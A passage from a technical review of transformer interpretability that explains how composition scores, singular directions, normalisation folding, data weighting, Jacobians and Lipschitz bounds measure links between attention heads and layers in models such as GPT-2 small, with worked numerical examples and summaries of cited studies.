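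In a real language model we don't know the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head responds to only a few features, and these lie along its singular directions, then only a few of the 64 terms should be large. Attention depends on differences between scores, so they used terms that add up to one token's score minus the average score for the others. They measured sparsity as the square of the terms' mean absolute value, divided by the mean of their squares. This is 1 if all 64 terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

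In Pythia-160M, the terms for heads in the indirect-object circuit became sparser during training. The trend disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values. This control addresses the concern about the counting rule and shows that a few large singular values don't cause the sparsity. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. Some heads showed little sparsity, perhaps because they use many features.

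The test is still indirect. A few large terms show that the tokens lie far along particular singular directions, but these directions might not represent anything specific. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that many features could share some of them.

### Several functions in one head

If singular directions separate a head's functions, a full score may combine several unrelated links. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for such functions by learning which singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave each direction in the attention heads and MLP layers an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Training pushed as many weights as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. In the OV and MLP matrices, a low-weight direction received its input mostly from an altered prompt, so the method tests whether the model needs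 that direction to carry the correct information.

| Task | Directions kept | Exact match with the original | Accuracy after and before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.77 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 3.2% | 0.86 | 0.75, 0.77 |
| Choosing a greater number | 4.8% | 0.33 | not reported |

The method works well on the pronoun task and reasonably well on the indirect-object task, but its exact match of 0.33 on the number task suggests that the kept directions leave out something important. On all three tasks, the learned selection reproduced the model's predictions better than choosing the strongest directions or random ones.

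Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions with different roles in name mover 9.6. One separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds strongly to names, often more at their first mention than at later ones. The strongest direction mainly responds to the first token of a text, whatever the task. An earlier head that writes along this strongest direction could have a high component score with 9.6 even if it has little to do with names.

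These descriptions come from a small set of prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues state that they have no formal justification for equating singular directions with functions. Their method also can't find a function that lies between singular directions, because it only adjusts the strength of the directions the SVD provides.

### High scores with little signal

A component score measures how strongly the later head would respond to a direction if something wrote along it. It doesn't measure how much the earlier head writes. If the earlier head gives attention weight α to a token with stream vector y, its j-th component adds ασⱼ(aⱼ·y)uⱼ to the receiving token's stream. Ignoring layer normalisation, the later map's response has length

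α σⱼ |aⱼ·y| ‖Buⱼ‖

The component score contains only the last factor, divided by ‖B‖_F. Two components can both score 0.3 even if one's singular value is a hundred times the other's. A component can also have a large singular value but write nothing if the head attends elsewhere or the tokens it attends to have no part along aⱼ.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads in much the same way, as channels that open only under certain conditions. The receiving token and the attended token must match a pair of singular directions in the QK matrix, and the attended token must also lie along an input direction of the OV matrix. In Llama 3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, one head in layer 11 has a pair of QK directions for words about festivals and seasonal events. This head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween",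 and the attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set that pair's singular value to zero.

They also found that the amount a head sends depends on the word. They estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by measuring how far the word shifts the model's answers to 150 questions. Words that shifted the answers more tended to lie further along the strongest key and value directions. The same component may therefore send a strong signal from a famous name and almost none from a common word.

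Cho and colleagues had a language model describe the texts that activate each direction. Some of the descriptions predicted new activations very accurately, but many singular directions received a score of zero. They caution that accurate predictions don't prove the directions are meaningful, since the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. They also note that a singular direction may combine several features, or represent only part of a feature that spans several directions.

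GPT-2 small has an example of a strong alignment that carries little signal. When Merullo and colleagues searched all earlier heads for components that head 9.9's queries read, 8.3.0 scored highest, though it is not part of the known inhibition mechanism. Removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, but injecting large multiples of its output direction into the model did change 9.9's attention to the two names. So 9.9 can read this direction, but on these prompts 8.3 normally writes little along it that affects the choice between the names. Multiplying the component score by the singular value would not have revealed this, because 8.3.0 is already the strongest component of its head.

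The link may matter on other text. Head 8.3 tends to attend to nouns that suit the current verb. It gives about 35 per cent of its attention to a likely object, such as "book" after "reading", and about 5 per cent to an unlikely one. Merullo and colleagues tested whether 8.3.0 passes this preference to 9.9 by adding its output direction, multiplied by −1,000, to the stream. On average, 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9 to 12 per cent, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

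## Does the result depend on how the weights are written down?

Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. If a measure gives them different values, it partly reflects how the weights are written down. Several changes to a transformer's weights leave its output the same, and most of the measures so far give the same value after some of these changes but not others.

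### Changes inside a head

Let R be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix. If we replace a head's W_V with RW_V and its W_O with W_O R⁻¹, both stored matrices change, but their product does not:

(W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

In the simplest case, we double W_V and halve W_O, which leaves their product W_OW_V unchanged. The QK matrix also stays the same if we replace W_K with RW_K and W_Q with (R⁻¹)ᵀW_Q, where R is any invertible matrix.

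These changes don't affect the composition score, because it is computed from the QK and OV products. The projection kernel uses W_O and W_K separately, but it doesn't change either, because it depends only on their spans and W_O R⁻¹ has the same span as W_O. The simple composition score can change. If we multiply one row of W_V by 10 and divide the matching column of W_O by 10, the head behaves as before, but that column's squared strength in the score falls to a hundredth of its former value. The effective rank of W_O can also change under this kind of rescaling.

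### Changes to the shared space

Let T be an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates of the shared space. A becomes TA and B becomes BT⁻¹, but the composite is still BT⁻¹TA = BA. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the composition score generally does change, and they count this as a limitation. Their projection kernel has the same limitation, since they prove only that rotations leave it unchanged.

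Suppose A writes along e₁ and B reads along e₁, both with strength 1. The cosine between the two directions is 1, and a signal of size 1 gets through. Take the shear

T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]  with  T⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

T leaves e₁ unchanged, so A still writes (1, 0), but B's row changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The signal is still 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. The cosine and the composition score both drop from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the projection kernel drops from 1 to 0.5. If the upper-right entry of T were 10 instead of 1, the cosine would be about 0.10.

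This is a problem for any score that allows values between "reads" and "does not read". If A writes one direction and B reads one direction, some T will turn any positive cosine into any other positive cosine. A score that no T can change must therefore be the same for all such pairs. For larger subspaces, the only property of the overlap that every T preserves is the number of A's dimensions that B sends to zero, and that count was useless for trained heads. Every graded measure of overlap needs an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and the measures so far have all used the ordinary dot product.

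Even the norm of BA can depend on the choice of coordinates. BA stays the same only if A's inputs and B's outputs keep their coordinates, but an attention head reads from and writes to the same stream. Changing the coordinates of the whole stream by an invertible matrix T turns the composite for V-composition into T(BA)T⁻¹, whose norm can differ. This doesn't change the effect on actual tokens, such as how much one head's output adds to another's attention score for two given words.

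### What normalisation rules out

A real transformer doesn't allow every T, because it normalises the stream before each layer reads it. Layer normalisation turns a stream vector x into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄1) / s(x) + β

Here x̄ is the mean of the entries of x, s(x) is their standard deviation, and 1 is the vector of ones. The learned gains γ multiply the result entry by entry (⊙), and the learned offsets β are then added. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries, which equals the length of x divided by √d.

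*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with RMS normalisation and no gains gives the same output after any rotation Q of its stream. We multiply the embedding and every write matrix by Q on the left, and every read matrix by Qᵀ on the right. Each layer then adds a rotated vector to a rotated stream, so x becomes Qx throughout. Rotation doesn't change length, so the RMS divisor stays the same, and the Qᵀ in the next read matrix undoes the rotation.

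The shear fails at the division step. It turns the stream vector (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long, but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. After the division, a token whose vector was (0, 1) would reach the next layer at 71 per cent of its proper strength and a token whose vector was (1, 0) at full strength, and no fixed matrix can correct both. For T to pass through the division, it has to multiply every vector's length by the same factor, so it must be a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform scaling. *DOTResize* (2025), a compression method that uses more general invertible matrices, has to split each one into a rotation and a remainder, and passes only the rotation through the normalisation.

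Doubling the embedding and everything every layer writes doubles the stream and the divisors, so the model's output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most implementations add to the divisor. But the signal size ‖BA‖_F doubles for Q- and K-composition, and quadruples for V-composition, where B also contains a write matrix. Signal sizes can therefore be compared within a model for one kind of composition, but their absolute values mean little.

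| Measure | New basis inside a head | All writes scaled equally | Rotation of the stream | Other invertible change of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension count | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Signal size | Same | Changes | Same | Can change |
| Composition score | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Projection kernel | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Simple composition score | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |

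The model computes lengths with the ordinary dot product, which gives us some reason to use it too. But each length enters the computation as one number per token, so the model's use of the dot product doesn't show that equal lengths in different directions matter equally to later layers. An inner product based on the model's activity on real text could be a better measure of how much different directions matter.

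All layers also have to use the same rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different one for each block, because the directions in which the stream varied most differed between blocks. To keep the output unchanged, they had to insert an extra matrix into the stream between blocks. Anyone who computes BA for such a model has to include those extra matrices, or A and B will be in different coordinate systems.

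### Folding in the gains

The rotation result assumes there are no gains, so we first have to fold any gains into the neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes. Folding multiplies each column of the next read matrix by the matching gain. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, W_in becomes W_in D.

Unless the gains are folded into B, BA is the wrong product. Suppose A writes (2, −1), B's stored row is (1, 2), and the gains are 3 and 1. The stored vectors are perpendicular, so the composition score is 0. But the model multiplies the first coordinate by 3 before applying B, so B's effective row is (3, 2). The signal is then 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, and the score is 0.50.

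The stored weights also depend on an arbitrary split of scale between each gain and the matrices that read its output. If we double one gain and its offset, and halve the matching column of every matrix that reads them, the model's outputs stay the same, but a score computed from the stored weights can change. Once the gain is folded into those matrices, each folded matrix is the same for every such split.

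If we instead multiplied A by the gains and left B alone, A would write (6, −1) and the signal would still be 4, but the score would be 0.29. It is better to fold the gains into B because the normalisation measures the stream's length before applying them. Each later layer also has its own gains, so folding them into A would make A's output direction depend on which layer reads it.

### Removing the mean

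Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the stream that lies along the vector of ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this special treatment of one direction as the reason layer normalisation, unlike RMS normalisation, does not allow every rotation.

Subtracting the mean is a linear map, C = I − 11ᵀ/d, so we can move it into the weights. If we replace each write matrix W_out with CW_out and centre the embedding in the same way, the stream's mean stays at zero and the subtraction no longer has any effect. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to convert a model with layer normalisation into one with RMS normalisation, which extends their result to models such as GPT-2.

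Without centring, the composition score can be too low or too high. If half of A's squared strength lies along the vector of ones, no later layer reads that half, but it still adds to ‖A‖_F. Removing it raises the score by a factor of 1.41 if B was already centred. If B was not centred either, the stored weights can show a strong connection along the vector of ones that doesn't exist in the model.

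### The divisor stays behind

No fixed matrix can absorb s(x), because it depends on everything in the stream at that token. After folding and centring, the later map receives A's output a as

√d · a / ‖x‖

As the stream gets longer, later layers read the same output more weakly. If the embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small were perpendicular and equally long, heads in the second layer would read a sum of three such vectors, which is √3 times as long as each one. Heads in the twelfth layer would read a sum of 23, so the first attention layer's output would reach them at 36 per cent of its strength in the second layer. Real outputs are neither perpendicular nor equally long, so the true figure will differ. The later layer could compensate with larger gains or weights, but the composition score divides by ‖B‖_F, so it would be the same either way.

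Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the norms of OV matrices in GPT-2 small gradually increase with depth. Later heads may need to write more strongly to affect a residual stream with a larger norm, but the researchers did not test this explanation. QK norms are largest in the first layer and fall with depth. Trends in stored norms are hard to interpret because doubling all the LayerNorm gains and offsets before an attention layer and halving its W_Q, W_K and W_V would cut its stored QK norms to a quarter without changing what the heads do.

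The divisor matters less when we compare several earlier heads as sources for one later head. At each token, the later head divides all their outputs by the same number, so their ranking by size doesn't change. But keys come from different tokens with different divisors, so the same written vector has more influence on attention at a token whose stream vector is short.

### Biases

The layers of GPT-2 small also add fixed vectors, called biases, and folding makes some of them larger, because the offsets β add W_in β to the bias that follows. A bias on the writing side is the same at every token and carries no information about the text, so leaving it out of A does little harm. The query bias can matter more. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the attention score (up to the fixed divisor) is

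xᵀW_QK y + xᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀ W_K y + b_Qᵀb_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token y the head could attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The third term varies with y and raises the attention scores of tokens that lie along W_Kᵀb_Q, whatever the query. An earlier head that writes along this direction can therefore redirect attention even if the K score is low.

Elhage and colleagues suggest handling biases by adding a dimension to the stream that always equals one. Ahmad and colleagues did this, then applied the SVD to the enlarged matrices to look for separate functions within heads. This puts the weights and biases into one matrix, but the value of the extra coordinate is arbitrary. Setting it to 10 and dividing the biases by 10 would leave the model the same but generally change the singular values and directions. Keeping b_Qᵀ W_K as a separate reader avoids this choice.

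### How far the scores move in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both measures before and after folding the gains and centring the weights. They compared the top 20 arrows for each kind of composition.

| Top arrows that stayed the same | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Output to key | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Output to value | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
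| Total | 57 of 60 | 16 of 60 |

They also correlated the old and new values for all 16 ways of pairing two heads' matrices. For the kernel, the average correlation was 0.989. For the composition score, the lowest correlation was 0.546, for the pairing of keys and outputs. The composition score's average for same-type pairings was 0.05 for both the old and new values, so the average alone does not show that the ranking changed.

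Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as evidence that the kernel is robust and may capture something intrinsic to the heads. That robustness is convenient, but some of the change in the composition score is a correction, because the stored weights omit the gains. When they tested how well each measure finds labelled heads, they used the original weights, so the composition score might do better with folded weights.

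The kernel's stability may also have a geometric cause. If only k coordinates have unusual gains and the rest share one value, folding leaves at least 64 − k dimensions of a head's read subspace unchanged, so the kernel can change by at most k. But one very large gain can concentrate most of B's strength in a single direction, and the composition score then depends almost entirely on that direction.

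The composition score changed most for pairings that involve only queries and keys, and Yamagiwa and colleagues do not explain why. One likely cause is that folding multiplies the QK matrix by the gains on both sides, because queries and keys both read the stream, but multiplies the OV matrix on only one side. This can't be the whole explanation, since the kernel, which uses each matrix separately, shows the same pattern more weakly.

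TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, folded and centred weights by default in the June 2025 version that Yamagiwa and colleagues used. Version 3, released in April 2026, added a way of loading models that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for preprocessing. Two researchers who compute the same composition score on the same model can now get quite different diagrams, depending on how they load it.

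### A safe order of preprocessing

To compute these measures for a model with layer normalisation, we can proceed as follows:

1. Multiply every read matrix by its layer's gains, and move the offsets into the biases.
2. Multiply the resulting read matrices by C on the stream side, and centre the embedding and every write matrix.
3. Form the QK and OV matrices, and keep the query-bias term b_Qᵀ W_K separate.
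4. Compute the scores and their random baselines from these matrices, rotating only within the 767 dimensions that remain after centring.

With RMS normalisation, step 2 drops out and the baselines use all d dimensions.

On the reading side, the gains must be applied before the centring. Suppose B's stored row is (1, 1) and the gains are 3 and 1. Applying the gains gives (3, 1), and subtracting the mean of 2 gives (1, −1), which is what the model computes. Centring first turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so B appears to read nothing.

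## What changes when real inputs and nonlinear steps are included?

Even with the gains and the mean handled correctly, BA describes what B would receive if A's inputs pointed in every direction equally often. Wang presents composition scores as a description of the channels that a model's weights permit, which may not match how much the model uses each channel on any actual text. Measuring that use requires the inputs.

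### Weighting by the inputs

Let x be an input to A, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over a chosen set of inputs. This is the second-moment matrix. For any direction f of length one, fᵀΣf is the mean square of the inputs' component along f. The squared length of a vector is the trace of the vector times its own transpose, so

E‖BAx‖² = E tr(BA xxᵀ AᵀBᵀ) = tr(BA Σ AᵀBᵀ) = ‖BAΣ^(1/2)‖_F²

where E is the average over the inputs and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The middle step works because BA is the same for every input, so only xxᵀ needs averaging. If the inputs have no preferred direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity and we are back to ‖BA‖_F² times a constant.

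We can get a data-weighted composition score by replacing A with AΣ^(1/2) throughout the original formula. The chance level for the squared score is still 1/d, because it doesn't depend on A's singular values.

Suppose A turns input direction f₁ into output direction u₁ with strength 10, and f₂ into u₂ with strength 1. One later map reads u₁ with strength 5, and another reads u₂ with strength 5. Their composition scores with A, computed from the weights alone, are 1.00 and 0.10. The table gives the root-mean-square signal that each later map receives on four sets of inputs.

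| Inputs to A | Map reading u₁ | Map reading u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1 along both f₁ and f₂ | 50 | 5 |
| Size 1 along f₂, nothing along f₁ | 0 | 5 |
| Size 1 along f₂, size 0.1 along f₁ | 5 | 5 |
| Size 1 along f₂, and size 1 along f₁ on one token in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |

The second set of inputs never contains A's strong input direction, so the link with the nearly perfect score carries no signal. The last row shows how an average can hide a strong but rare signal. The first map's signal is ten times weaker than the second's on average, but ten times stronger on the rare token.

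The second moment also counts components that are the same on every input. If x always has a component of 10 along some direction, that component adds 100 to Σ along that direction but carries no information about the text. Subtracting the mean input first turns Σ into the covariance matrix, which excludes these constants.

For an attention head, x should be the attention-weighted average of the normalised stream vectors, since that is what the OV matrix multiplies. Using single-token vectors instead would overstate the output variance by a factor of 100 for a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens with independent vectors. We can also divide each output by the receiving token's normalisation divisor before averaging, which supplies the scale factor that the weights alone could not.

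### Do heads in one layer use the same subspaces?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used this kind of weighting on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They had split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few on any one input. The pieces that make the model attend to the previous token were spread across most of the six heads in layer 1, and the researchers wanted to know whether those heads all move the same information.

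For a head with OV matrix W, the matrix WᵀW describes which directions the head reads and how strongly, and WWᵀ does the same for the directions it writes. To compare two heads' read matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply them entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the product of the two Frobenius norms. The similarity is 1 if the matrices are the same up to scale, and 0 if the heads read from perpendicular subspaces. They compare write matrices in the same way.

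To include the data, they subtract the mean from the layer's input vectors and find the principal axes, the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. They scale each axis by the variation along it, then multiply W by the scaled axes before forming the read and write matrices. This replaces W with WΣ^(1/2), where Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix, apart from a constant and a rotation of the inputs.

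The construction is closely related to the data-weighted signal. The entry-by-entry products of an earlier head's weighted write matrix AΣAᵀ and a later map's read matrix BᵀB sum to ‖BAΣ^(1/2)‖_F². The similarity differs from the squared composition score only in its denominator, so two matching heads with 64 equal singular values have a similarity of 1 but a composition score of 0.125. However, Bushnaq and colleagues compare only heads in the same layer, so their results don't concern one head reading another's output.

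Without data weighting, they derive an approximate chance level for two random heads with m dimensions each in a stream of d dimensions:

m / (d + m + 1)

The model has m = 128 and d = 768, so the formula gives 0.143, and 1,000 simulated pairs gave the same value. No such formula exists for weighted matrices, so the paper multiplies random matrices by the same scaled axes and simulates. The simulation is necessary because uneven data make unrelated heads look alike. If the inputs varied along only one direction, any two heads that respond to it would have a read similarity of exactly 1.

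Against this baseline, the effects were weak. The previous-token heads' read subspaces were about as similar as chance would predict or slightly less similar, and their write subspaces were about as similar as chance would predict or slightly more similar. The strongest previous-token head's read subspace was about as similar to those of two other heads as chance would predict, and much less similar to those of the rest.

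Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the heads may divide the work to carry more information than one head could. That is plausible, but they go too far in calling the subspaces non-overlapping in a section heading. Random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap considerably, and most of these heads' subspaces overlap about that much.

They also computed the weighting using only the tokens on which one piece of the key weights matters. This piece responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and matters on about 16 per cent of tokens. They again found that the heads read from rather different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than chance would predict. An advantage of data weighting is that this kind of filtering can isolate one behaviour of a head that has several. Filtering would have made little difference for the previous-token behaviour, because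 its pieces are active on nearly every token.

### A nonlinear step between the maps

An earlier head's output can also reach a later map through an MLP layer, which applies an activation function to each neuron. We can describe this path by including the MLP's input matrix in A and its output matrix in B. A and B then share the neuron space, which has 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

The simplest activation function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D whose diagonal entries are 1 for neurons with positive input and 0 for the rest. The composite is therefore BDA, where D depends on the whole input, including what other layers have added to it.

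With a nonlinear step between the maps, A can affect B's output even when BA is 0. Suppose A writes 1 to each of two neurons, and B subtracts the second neuron from the first. BA is 0, but BDA is 1 when only the first neuron is on and −1 when only the second is. If each neuron is independently on half the time, BDA is 1 on a quarter of inputs, −1 on a quarter and 0 on the rest. The single number BA is replaced by a distribution with a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 0.71.

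Averaging D first and then multiplying would miss this, since it gives 0 again. Writing out the squared norm shows what we need to know:

‖BDA‖_F² = Σᵢ Σⱼ DᵢDⱼ (BᵀB)ᵢⱼ (AAᵀ)ᵢⱼ

Its average depends on how often each pair of neurons is on together. The random-rotation baseline also fails here, because a rotation mixes the neurons and changes which are on. Shuffling the neurons of A relative to those of B is a better baseline.

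For smooth activation functions, D contains the slope of the function at each neuron's current value. BDA is then the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the input. It is the linear map that best approximates the effect of a small change to that input. We can calculate the same norms and scores for BDA as for BA.

A Jacobian can include normalisation and attention as well. For RMS normalisation without gains it is

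(√d / ‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The first factor is the usual divisor. The second removes any change along x, because lengthening a vector has no effect if the next layer rescales it.

The Jacobian can underestimate a link when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share α, the slope of α with respect to the difference between their scores is α(1 − α). This is 0.25 when α is 0.5, and about 0.01 when α is 0.99. In the second case, the Jacobian would show almost no link into the head's queries, even if that link is why the head attends to the first token.

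A slope also gives only the effect per unit of change, however large the earlier signal is. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply the slope from one weight piece to another by the earlier piece's activation and by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the model depends on the earlier piece on that input. When they combine results across inputs, they divide by the earlier piece's total importance and by the later piece's root-mean-square activation, so that links between pieces of different sizes are comparable.

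### The worst case over all inputs

When we need a guarantee rather than an average, we can look for the largest effect any input allows. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) study this in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* as the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in a network's output to the change in input that caused it. It equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. They prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two matrices with a ReLU layer between them, so in practice we have to use bounds.

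If no activation function has a slope above 1, the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed the product of the matrices' spectral norms. This bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the strongest output direction of one matrix onto the strongest input direction of the next. The diagonal matrix D of activation slopes has a limited ability to turn one direction into another, so the product tends to overestimate the constant.

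Scaman and Virmaux tighten it with a method called SeqLip. For two matrices, SeqLip is the maximum of ‖BDA‖₂ over every D with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces that D. For more layers, they split each inner matrix's singular values between its two neighbours by taking square roots, find the maximum for each neighbouring pair separately, and multiply the results. With 20 or fewer neurons per layer, they can try every on-off pattern. For larger layers, they search for the maximum step by step, and the result was within 1 per cent of the best value whenever they could check.

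When one singular value dominates each matrix, the improvement for each activation layer comes down to an alignment factor:

max |σ₁v₁u₁ + σ₂v₂u₂ + … + σₙvₙuₙ|

Here u is A's strongest output direction, v is B's strongest input direction, and the maximum is over all σᵢ between 0 and 1. Switching off every neuron where the product vᵢuᵢ has the wrong sign gives the maximum. In the two-neuron example, u is (1, 1)/√2 and v is (1, −1)/√2. They are perpendicular, but switching off the second neuron gives a factor of 1/2.

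For random directions, the factor tends to 1/π, or about 0.32, as the number of neurons n grows. Each component has an average absolute value of √(2/(πn)), so the average of |vᵢuᵢ| is 2/(πn). The n products therefore sum to 2/π in absolute value, and the half with the right sign contributes 1/π. Without the activation function, two random directions among 3,072 neurons would typically have a cosine of about 0.018. Unrelated linear maps therefore overlap little in a wide shared space, but in the worst case a nonlinear step can remove much of that separation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, restates both the bound and the limit.

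With five such matrices, the four activation layers would lower the simple bound by a factor of about 100, or π⁴. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the most one can hope for, because the singular vectors of real layers aren't independent and the second singular value may not be negligible. Their general theorem shows how quickly the benefit fades. If r is the ratio of the second singular value to the first in both matrices, and m is the alignment factor, the theorem multiplies the simple bound by

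√((1 − 2r)m² + 2r + r²)

Once r exceeds about 0.41, this is above 1 for every m, so the theorem offers no improvement, though computing SeqLip directly may still give one. GPT-2 uses the GELU activation function, whose slope ranges from −0.13 to 1.13, so the bounds need a small adjustment for GPT-2.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, combine input weighting with Jacobians to choose new directions for each layer. They were looking for directions that later layers use, with as few links as possible between one layer and the next. The method works as follows:

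1. Record each layer's activations on a dataset, subtract the mean and rotate to the principal axes. Drop the axes with almost no variation, and rescale the others so that all vary equally.
2. Start from the last layer, where the principal axes keep their original scale, and work backwards. At each earlier layer, compute the Jacobian from its rescaled axes to the next layer's finished directions, on every input.
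3. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and take its SVD. The input directions of this matrix become the layer's new directions. Drop those with a strength near zero, and scale the rest by their strengths.
4. Measure the link between each pair of directions in neighbouring layers on every input, and take the root mean square.

If the next layer only applies a matrix W, the Jacobian in step 2 is WΣ^(1/2) up to a rotation, and the squared strengths in step 3, averaged over the inputs, add up to the data-weighted signal.

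Step 4 uses integrated gradients, which multiply the earlier direction's activation by the average slope along a straight path from zero activations to the actual ones. This reduces the problem with firmly attending heads, because the path can pass through points where the slope is still large.

In small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, the new directions always needed fewer links than plain principal axes to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. About 25 links between neighbouring layers were enough. In each layer, one new direction captured nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, while the principal axes spread it over several.

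Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The edit supplies part of the answer, so some increase was likely, but the increase still shows that later layers use the direction.

Results were mixed on one-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Across five training runs, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 principal axes between the attention and MLP layers that seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 of the new directions. The new directions needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five models, but fewer across the MLP layer in only three. Overall, they were no easier to interpret than the principal axes.

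The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as the principal axes did, and most of the others had no clear meaning. With either set of directions, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the links before the prediction error rose by 0.1, which they acknowledge is a large increase. The new directions were slightly but inconsistently better than the principal axes. Their advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but the researchers found no separate modules in either model.

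Some researchers suspect that language models have more features than dimensions. If so, no set of perpendicular directions can give each feature its own direction, however well the directions are weighted.

### Fitting a map between two layers

Using BA assumes that the stream delivers A's output to B unchanged, but layers in between may erase it or respond to it. To include their effect, one can record the stream at two layers and fit a linear map from the earlier state to the later one.

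In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) built maps that predict a token's stream vector from the same token's vector up to ten layers earlier. They used 250,000 tokens of text in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2,304 stream dimensions. They judged the predictions along features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

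For many layer 10 features, the map predicted over 95 per cent of the variance (R² above 0.95) when the earlier state was one or four layers back. Predictions worsened with distance and were generally worse for layer 20. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add new features beside old ones, while later layers overwrite more of what is already there.

They then replaced the actual stream vectors with predicted ones at 5 of the 256 positions in a text. With predictions from ten layers back, the rise in perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error, was 7.1 per cent of the rise caused by setting the vectors to zero. With predictions from fewer than five layers back, it was under 1.2 per cent of that rise. Replacing the vectors at every position with predictions from ten layers back raised perplexity by at most 13.5 per cent.

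They also estimate how many dimensions the linear transport uses. Canonical correlations ρᵢ measure how well the best-matched directions of the two states predict each other, and the effective dimension is

(Σᵢ ρᵢ²)² / Σᵢ ρᵢ⁴

The effective dimension was 2,198 for one layer, 1,453 for seven and 1,291 for ten. The formula measures only how even the correlations are, regardless of their size, so a high effective dimension doesn't mean that a linear map predicts well. If every correlation were 0.1, the effective dimension would be the full 2,304, though a linear map could predict only 1 per cent of the variance along each direction.

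A good prediction also doesn't prove that the stream carried a feature forward. If a later layer computes something new that varies with an old feature on this text, the fitted map will predict it just as well. The replacement test doesn't separate these cases, because it only checks whether the predicted vector is good enough for the layers that follow. The study covers one model and two target layers, and it leaves out anything that attention moves between tokens.

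### The choice of inputs

The bound ‖BAx‖ ≤ ‖BA‖₂‖x‖ holds for every input, including kinds of text nobody has tried. Data-weighted numbers describe more accurately what a model does on the chosen inputs, but they guarantee nothing about other inputs. They can also change when A and B do not, because further training of an earlier layer changes the vectors that reach A.

Rare inputs are the hardest to cover. If a direction occurs on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens will miss it about nine times in ten. Large samples can require a lot of compute when each input needs its own Jacobian. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues used 51 million tokens to find the principal axes but only 512,000 for the Jacobians, which still took about 24 hours of GPU time. They think TinyStories-1M may have given better results partly because they could use a larger dataset for it.

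A link that is strong in the weights but weak on the data may be unused, or the text may not include cases where the model uses it. Component 8.3.0 of GPT-2 small could fit either explanation, because a name mover could read it but it carried little signal on prompts with two names. To find out, we can search a large body of text for the tokens that lie furthest along A's strong input direction and measure the signal on those.

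## Do large weights between learned features show real influence?

A strong link between two attention heads shows that something can pass between them, but not what. To find out, researchers look at links between learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. Each link is a single number, the virtual weight, which they can compute without running the model. In trained models, however, some of the largest virtual weights join features that seem unrelated.

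### The weight between two features

Virtual weights are easiest to define with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer, giving nearly the same output for the same input, but it has many more units and only a few of them are active on any one token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  output = W_dec z + b_dec

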